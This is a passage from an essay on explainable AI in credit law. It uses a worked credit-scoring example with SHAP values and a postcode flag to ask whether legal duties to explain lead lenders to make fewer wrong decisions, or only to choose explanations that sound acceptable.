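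*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that companies should justify their decisions to consumers, and objects to treating technical explanation as sufficient for legal compliance. To justify its decision to the refused applicant, the lender would have to address whether 0.60 is an accurate estimate and whether it should use her postcode at all. It can't answer either question with the SHAP values of 0.125 and 0.175.

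### Whether a duty to explain prevents careless decisions

Laws that require explanations might prevent harm even if few people succeed in overturning a decision. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), despite its title, lists better and more just decisions among the main purposes of giving reasons in law. The idea is that people decide more carefully if they know they will have to explain themselves. For example, a judge who can't write a convincing justification may change her mind before ruling.

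This can't work the same way for a model, because explaining a score doesn't change it. The duty to explain has to influence the people who build and approve the model. If the lender's managers know that thousands of refusal letters will mention a flagged postcode, they may remove the flag before release. In the earlier example, a model retrained without the flag would give the applicant 0.40, and she would get her loan without knowing that the duty had helped her.

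The same duty could instead encourage managers to look for explanations that sound acceptable. Bordt and colleagues' results show how much freedom they would have in choosing them. Choosing explanations this way would be riskier for the lender if an outside examiner could run the model.

Which effect is stronger depends on how lenders behave. None of the legal and philosophical works discussed here measures whether lenders make fewer wrong decisions when they have to explain them. The Consumer Credit Directive may make that easier to study, if lenders record how many refusals they reverse on review and which errors they find. A fall in reversals would not by itself show that decisions had improved, because applicants might have stopped asking for reviews. Researchers would also have to check a random sample of unchallenged refusals.
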